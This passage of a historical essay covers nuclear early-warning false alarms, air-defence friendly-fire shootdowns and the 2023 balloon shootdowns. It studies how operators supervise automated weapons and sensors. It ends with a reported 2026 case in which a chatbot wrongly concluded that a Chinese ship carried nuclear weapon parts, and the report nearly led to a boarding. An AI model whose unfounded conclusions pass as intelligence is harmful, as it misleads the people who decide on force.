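Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Kimball (2019) says both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in nuclear readiness, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats to tell allies the same. Brown's account was secret, written soon after the event, and addressed to someone who could check it, but he was also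 defending a system he was responsible for.

It is also uncertain whether a well-known story is about this alarm. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979 in its 2012 account, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The 2,200 fits June 1980 better, because the fault that month mostly produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

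### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that its lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for transmission after NORAD's computers had analysed the data. NORAD's own screens therefore showed no attack, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

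The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody reacted. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives this sequence for 3 June:

| Minutes after first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
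| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and shortly afterwards 220 that have apparently already landed |
| 12–32 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference; Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32–33 | The conference ends and SAC cancels its alert |

Officers had reason to doubt the display because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and they differed between command posts. SAC alerted its crews anyway, as it did even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

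NORAD's engineers then installed software to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The test caused another false alarm on 6 June, when the error recurred and the new software failed to stop the false messages. SAC's crews started their engines again.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that the computer was only a burglar alarm and had no direct part in decisions to retaliate. Brown called the situation "very serious", partly because repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are compatible, because a force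 can come close to an unnecessary and provocative alert while still several steps from a launch.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the system was new. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. Close to the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up, and sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket flames.

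Soviet ground radars could not detect an American missile for roughly the first half of its flight, so Petrov, who had to report within minutes, could not wait for them to confirm the warning. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that five missiles were too few for a first strike, that he distrusted the new system, and that the staff watching the satellite's images saw no launch. He was never certain, and 30 years later he said the odds that he was right had been 50–50.

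Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His report would have gone to the General Staff, and the political leadership would then have had to decide whether to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) repeats the popular version, in which only his doubt prevented a Soviet launch. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman in *The Washington Post*, Petrov said that the computers had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically because they had detected several launches. If so, his report gave his superiors a reason to disbelieve an alert they had already received.

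Accounts differ on what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no leader could even have considered a launch on the evidence of a single system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. Bruce Blair, however, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

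A mistaken launch would have required the General Staff to accept the warning, the leadership to act without radar confirmation, and someone with authority to give the order. The probability of a launch was one in eight if each step had an even chance, and one in 1,000 if each had a one in ten chance. No public evidence shows which figure is closer. A probability nearer the lower figure seems more likely, because a leader who waited about ten more minutes for the radars would probably have found that they didn't confirm the warning.

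### RYaN, a computer index of danger

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was meanwhile trying to detect an attack before any launch. In its RYaN programme, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual blood drives. The programme also used a computer model in Moscow to calculate an index of the strategic balance.

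A secret 1990 US report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the model. The National Security Archive obtained the report in 2015. According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 percent or above and dangerously inferior below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

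The index measured relative strength. The KGB inferred the danger of attack from it by assuming that the United States would be tempted to strike once it was far enough ahead. Nobody could check this assumption or the thresholds against experience. The reports from abroad were not a reliable independent check either. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

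The model's results reportedly went to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, once a month. Their influence is uncertain. The advisory board, citing Soviet military alerts during a NATO exercise in November 1983, believed that Soviet fear was genuine and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argued from Eastern European archives that RYaN was still in its early stages in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. No public document shows that a fall in the index led to an order. RYaN is better evidence that a model can give an alarming assumption a precise-looking score than that a computer pushed leaders towards war.

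### A research rocket from Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket, whose speed and early path resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. One such missile could have started a larger attack by setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar's crew.

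The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase linked him to his defence minister and senior commanders. They had perhaps ten minutes before a real missile could have hit. Within several minutes the radar showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it fell into the Arctic Ocean. The next day Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some observers suspected he was exaggerating, since he was under heavy criticism over the war in Chechnya.

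The radar had worked correctly, unlike the warning equipment in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the failure was administrative. Governments later worked on better notification of launches, which addresses this cause but would not have prevented a false alarm caused by a faulty chip.

### How much human judgement contributed

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible mistake. The Soviet Union later reduced its own human safeguards with Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system. The five alarms give Brown some support, since a person rejected the warning each time, but the evidence available to those people varied greatly. In 1979 and 1980 they could compare NORAD's output with data that had reached them by another route. In 1960 and 1983 they had to reason about what an enemy would plausibly do, which is a weaker check because a real attack could begin with a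 few missiles aimed at command posts. Petrov's rule that five missiles were too few would have led him to dismiss such an attack.

How much human judgement mattered also depends on the automatic rule it is compared with. A machine that acted on NORAD's processed messages alone would have responded to false attacks in November 1979 and three times in 1980. One that acted on any single sensor's report would have done so in 1960 and 1983. A machine that required infrared satellites and radar to agree would probably have ignored all of these. The Norwegian rocket is harder to judge, because it was a real launch, which both kinds of sensor can detect. Much of the credit that usually goes to human judgement therefore belongs to the independent sensors.

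People also caused false alarms or made them worse:

- On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw missiles from Cuba, operators of an American radar reported a missile heading for Florida. According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), they were running a test tape when a real satellite appeared, and they confused the two. The alarm ended when nothing exploded.
- Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of another alarm like that of November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes test data passing as real on two consecutive days the following March. On the second day, staff in Colorado gave a wrong instruction and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers caught both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.
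- On 3 June 1980, Hart and Goldwater found, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference automatically set off preparations to launch the Pacific airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. During the same alarm, according to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), the Atlantic command wrongly reported that it too had signs of an attack.

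The last case shows how a sensible human decision can set off a routine that no longer fits the situation. In October 1979, by contrast, the duty officer kept a false alarm from spreading by departing from the rules. Following them would have brought in more senior people with a few minutes left and, as Odom put it, only uncertain data to give them.

Low tension with Moscow may also have made the November 1979 alarm easier to doubt, as the Union of Concerned Scientists argues. Sagan, in work that the National Security Archive summarises, suggests that if tension had been higher, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same moment, officers might have launched bombers or gone further. People also rejected false warnings in 1962 and 1983, when relations were bad, but two cases are too few to show how reliably they would do so.

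The Soviet reaction to American false alarms was another source of risk. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's Soviet specialist, was more worried, writing that such alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. It remains unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed either alert as it happened.

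### What the surviving record leaves out

Most of the documents behind this history are American because the United States has declassified far more than Russia has, but the American record is also incomplete. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would fix the problem with as little publicity as possible. When a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war, Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, opposed it, warning of debates "we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system. The alarm of 28 May 1980 did not become public until 2012, and officials declassified one of the Pentagon's June 1980 progress reports only in January 2025. The main evidence for Petrov's alarm is what Soviet officers said years later.

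The number of serious cases is also small. American officers held at least seven threat assessment conferences between January 1978 and June 1980, and none ended in a launch. Like the long absence of nuclear war, that record rules out only very high risks. If each conference had carried a 35 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all seven without one. The details give better grounds for optimism, since in most of these cases officers found the error within minutes and never called the president.

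The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. If leaders had believed one of these alarms and started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. The surviving histories will therefore tend to include only alarms that ended well, whether the chance of disaster each time was 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The bias is only partial, because a limited nuclear exchange would have left survivors and records. It also distorts the evidence about final outcomes more than the evidence about earlier steps, so the record of who received a warning and which forces moved is still useful.

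None of these alerts came from a real nuclear attack, so they cannot show whether people would recognise one in time. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same staff could have coped if a real attack had followed the false alarm.

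## Mistaken shootdowns by air-defence crews and their computers

No one fired a weapon during any of the nuclear alarms between 1960 and 1995, but air-defence crews have fired in response to false alarms several times. Investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second.

### How an engagement runs

An engagement begins when radar detects an object and the computer starts a track, a continuously updated record of its position, height, speed and course. The system then sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Civil air traffic control uses some IFF modes, while others are military and encrypted. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

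The computer or an operator next classifies the track by comparing it with the flight profiles of known threats and labels it, for example, as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system may then recommend a target, and its firing mode determines whether an operator must approve the launch. The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it launches only after an operator authorises the shot, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop". In either mode, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

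Patriot's automatic mode leaves the crew little to do besides stopping the shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's reasoning. One of Patriot's engineers told John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few other objects could be mistaken for a warhead and commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so the army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each engagement.

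Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 militaries use air-defence systems. They examined 28 systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. They support new international law on autonomous weapons and present air defence as a warning.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.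 The data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending.

During the airliner's seven minutes in the air, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, turning hard at 30 knots, and coping with a fouled gun. The airliner had left an airfield that fighters also used, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure, and was heading for the ship. An operator's IFF console then showed a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield and had not moved it as the airliner flew on, so the console may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

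Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the contact. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was then about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the crew had also misread the airliner's speed and bearing.

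Crowe doubted that any of these errors decided the outcome. He thought that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an attacker could also have sent a civilian code or flown in a civilian air corridor. If he was right, the main cause was the rule that a contact counted as hostile until someone proved otherwise. That rule followed a missed attack in 1987, when Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark. The navy then told its captains they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first.

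Crowe had a stake in how the errors were judged, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts this with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475. Crowe also accepted that knowing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending could be significant.

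He recommended that the ship's large screens show "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, so that a captain under pressure could see the direction at a glance. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary had announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake through several failures:

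- **Classification.** The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.
- **Encrypted IFF.** The jet's transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning.
- **Unencrypted IFF.** All coalition aircraft used a second, simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it.
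- **Communications.** The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had little practice in recognising false alarms.

The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, had the crew waited. The American inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

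Commanders then left Patriot units in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and hit an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

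The standby rule failed because one order both prepared the launchers and released the shot. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight because the crews had followed their training.

By his count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The air force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask first, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested in a real attack.

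### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley begins his answer by explaining that automation changes the operator's job from carrying out each step to watching a machine do it, usually correctly. Because checks rarely find anything, operators check less. They also get less practice and lose track of the details of the situation. When the machine makes a mistake, they notice it late and have to work out what is happening before they can intervene.

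A more automated system may therefore need better-trained operators. They must know how the computer produces its results and where it tends to fail, and routine operation teaches them little about either. After 1991 the army instead reduced both training time and the experience of its crews. Its inquiry later criticised training for stressing "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley describes crews trained this way as brittle, like the software, because neither can handle a case it was not prepared for. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

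Hawley's account is partly personal, since the army had ignored his warnings. But he had made the argument in an unpublished paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, and a senior specialist on the army's inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that happened. His evidence explains how supervision can fail, though experiments are better suited to measuring how often it does.

Later training included cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the planned scenario. Crews also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

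He would keep automatic fire, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on checking every shot. He would train crews on difficult cases and have them learn from experience which situations the software handles well and which need a second look.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation.

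Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the error to the crew's failure to realign the system correctly to north after moving their vehicle. The system displayed the airliner more than 100 degrees from its true direction, so it appeared to be approaching the city when it was climbing away from the airport. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. He then fired without the required permission. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide.

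The radar had detected a real aircraft, and nothing on the screen would have revealed the wrong alignment. An outside source, such as a command centre with its own radar picture, could have exposed the error, which made the failed message especially serious. Most of this account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but considered Iran's explanation incomplete and blamed its authorities for leaving the airspace open.

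### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had launched missiles and drones at the carrier's group that night, and had tried to attack navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Marine Corps Times. The ship's system had labelled the two jets "unknown". People on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown object approaching the carrier looked like an enemy.

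Several means of correcting that belief had failed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their positions. A radar plane overhead also had problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A new shift had just taken over, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF fault, although they should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

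Investigators found that people across the carrier group had both the information and the time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). After the first shot, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us". The officer monitoring the battle for the group's commander took almost five minutes to give an order to hold fire, and the ship fired the second missile during that time. The public accounts don't give an exact decision time, though Fortune (2024) notes that earlier Houthi attacks had left sailors only seconds.

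In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

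The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to accept because the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. A navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

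Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the navy released its findings. He wrote that software faults had delayed IFF replies, position reports and electronic-warfare messages inside the ship's computer. By his account, one operator had identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck. Eyer relied on unnamed informants, so these details are less certain than the official findings.

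He also describes an automatic safeguard in which the ship's missile system queries a target before launch and does not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. If a fault blocks the reply, such as a failure in the ship's own identification equipment, the safeguard allows the shot.

### Three American jets over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

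That wording suggests a ground battery, but later reports pointed to a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributed this to people familiar with the matter, and Central Command declined to comment. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a journalist's account that a single jet had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The journalist's sources were three people who knew of the initial reports, and The War Zone could not confirm the account.

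Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the shootdown to the dispute over fully automated weapons. None of these official or press accounts establishes that automation played a part. If a pilot fired the missiles, the shootdown may have resulted more from problems with identification and coordination between allies than from a computer's decision to shoot.

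### Which way the errors ran

| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An accurate track, plus a misleading IFF code | A descending fighter | The crew, on the captain's order |
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The crew |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The same | The computer, once launchers were ready |
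| Flight 752 | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | A cruise missile | The operator |
| F/A-18, 2024 | An unknown contact | An anti-ship missile | The crew, on the captain's order |

The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a machine that was wrong. The Vincennes crew misread correct altitude data, but there is no sign that they considered the correct reading and rejected it, as algorithm aversion would require. They also trusted a misleading IFF reading. The two cases are often contrasted as trusting a wrong machine and overriding a correct one, which is a little too simple but still useful, because they call for different remedies. A general instruction to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to pay more attention to the radar's altitude data.

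A person decided to fire in four of the five cases, so requiring human approval would not have prevented those shootdowns. Automatic firing was decisive only for the F/A-18 in 2003, when an order to prepare led to an automatic launch. Automation had a wider effect earlier in the process, by influencing what people believed they were approving.

Silence also misled several crews. The airliner did not answer the Vincennes's radio warnings, and the Gettysburg's targets and the Tornado appeared to give no valid IFF reply. How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on how often friends fail to answer. As an illustration, suppose that enemies never reply, that friendly replies fail to arrive 1 per cent of the time, and that one in 21 contacts near a carrier is an enemy. A silent contact is then 83 per cent likely to be hostile. If a fault in the ship's equipment blocks half of all friendly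 replies, the likelihood falls to 9 per cent, but a crew unaware of the fault would still put it at 83 per cent.

The cases cannot establish whether automatic or manual firing is safer overall, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shoot down, and nobody publishes a count of the friendly aircraft that crews correctly spared in each mode. Holding fire can also be fatal, as it was in the attack on the Stark.

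### What carries over to nuclear warning

Air-defence error rates do not apply to nuclear warning centres. The Gettysburg's crew had faced real missiles that same night, so the base rate of attack was far higher than it is for such a centre. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a captain who waits may lose the ship and a mistaken shot can kill hundreds of people, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions.

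Air-defence crews and nuclear commanders have fairly similar amounts of time to decide. Rogers had less than five minutes, and an American president who waited for radar confirmation would have about two to seven. The chains of command differ more. A captain or a battery crew may fire in self-defence, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several command centres before it reaches someone who can order a launch. This gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, as officers did in November 1979. But the Gettysburg was also part of a wider command, and although people in it could have stopped the second shot, none of them acted in time.

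The shootdowns provide little evidence about escalation between states because only one of the six, the one by the Vincennes, killed an adversary's citizens. Four hit the shooter's own side or an ally, and in the other, Iran shot down flight 752 over its own territory.

The ways people and machines failed are more transferable. A hidden fault, an unchallenged wrong label, an ambiguous order, or classification criteria as broad as those the Tornado met could also mislead a nuclear command centre.

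Hawley's main remedy is for operators to learn from experience when they can trust a system. This would be harder for nuclear warning staff, who have no experience of a real attack.

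## Two recent false alarms, from adjusted radar and from a chatbot

NORAD, whose computers raised the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980, also watches for aircraft approaching North America. In February 2023, after NORAD made its radars more sensitive, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects, probably harmless balloons, in three days. In spring 2026, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The people who made these decisions had far more time than the crew of the Vincennes, and no weapon acted on its own.

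### Three objects in three days

A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. At a briefing two days later, NORAD's commander acknowledged that four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States undetected at the time (summarised in Erickson, 2023, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*). The obvious remedy was to lower the detection threshold.

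Birds and weather return radar echoes, as aircraft do, so software discards echoes that move slower than a cut-off speed, which operators call a velocity gate. A balloon drifts with the wind, so a gate that removes birds can remove the balloon too. FlightGlobal describes further filters for size and altitude. NORAD studied the radar data from the Chinese balloon's flight and lowered the gate to show slower objects with fainter echoes. A Canadian general at NORAD told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that the change risked more false contacts from birds and possibly even dust. He thought the change had probably made the later detections possible.

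The Pentagon announced that a fighter had shot down an object off the northern coast of Alaska on 10 February. Another fighter shot down a second object over Canada's Yukon on 11 February, and a third object fell into Lake Huron the next day.

The Lake Huron case is the best documented. Erickson (2023), in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, reproduces a briefing that VanHerck and Dalton gave on the evening of the shootdown. A radar contact appeared about 70 miles north of the border on the afternoon of 11 February and crossed into Montana. Fighters arrived shortly before dark and found nothing, and the radar operators lost the track. NORAD called it an anomaly. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but was not certain. Fighters intercepted it near Lake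 Michigan and followed it to Lake Huron. According to Copp (2023), in *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says*, the first missile missed and fell into the water. A second hit the object.

VanHerck could order pilots to fire on his own authority only after a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or a sign of hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into position to attack. He saw neither and judged that none of the three objects was a military threat, so the decision went to the political leadership. Officials gave two reasons for firing. The first, reported in PBS NewsHour's *White House defends decision to shoot down three unidentified objects* (2023), was that the objects flew low enough to endanger civilian aircraft. The second was possible spying. In CNN's *Adm. John Kirby Gives Briefing On Chinese Spy Balloon* (2023), the White House spokesman John Kirby said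 nothing indicated surveillance, but officials could not rule it out and wanted to "err on the side of safety".

Four days after the last shootdown, President Biden said that intelligence agencies thought the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He also repeated the radar explanation (Glesby 2023, *NORAD's Aerospace Warning Mission*). The shootdowns were not clearly mistakes, because air safety was a reason to remove even a harmless balloon. But that reason would also have applied to any balloon that drifted through the same airspace unseen before the filters changed.

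The radars had detected real objects, and the alarms were false only because those objects posed no threat. False alarms and people's readiness to act on them probably both rose in that tense week. Operators could see more slow objects, and a spy balloon had just crossed the country, which made another seem more likely. NORAD had sent fighters after unexplained contacts for years, and some of those turned out to be birds or weather. VanHerck believed NORAD had never before fired at anything in American airspace.

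It is unclear how much of the increase came from the filters. Dalton said only that the enhanced radar "may at least partly explain" it, and VanHerck also mentioned heightened alertness. Neither gave a count of contacts before and after the change.

Extra time did little to help identify the objects. If the Montana and Lake Huron contacts were the same object, NORAD had known about it for most of a day. Pilots eventually saw it, but it was small and slow, and they flew past too fast to describe it reliably. VanHerck refused to call any of the three a balloon or to link them to a country. The president therefore ordered the shootdowns knowing the objects were unidentified. A mistake would have done little harm, since objects that small could hardly have carried a crew.

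Lowering a sensor's threshold is much more dangerous when an automated response follows. In 2023, pilots and officials considered each new contact before anyone fired. A weapon set to fire at every unidentified contact would also have fired at the newly visible birds and balloons. Engineers can therefore change how a connected weapon behaves by adjusting only the sensor's filters.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

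Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story of the Chinese ship for CNN on 18 September 2026. The ship was in the Middle East during the American war with Iran. CNN's account, with details that other outlets relayed from it, gives this sequence:

| Step | What happened | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A Special Operations Command analyst asks a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list | Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product |
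| Interpretation | The chatbot combines public information with secret signals intelligence and concludes that the ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme | What the cargo really was |
| Formatting | The analyst uses AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation |
| Circulation | The report spreads across the military | Which checks it went through |
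| Preparation | Aircraft take off and an armed team gets ready to board | How close the team came to boarding |
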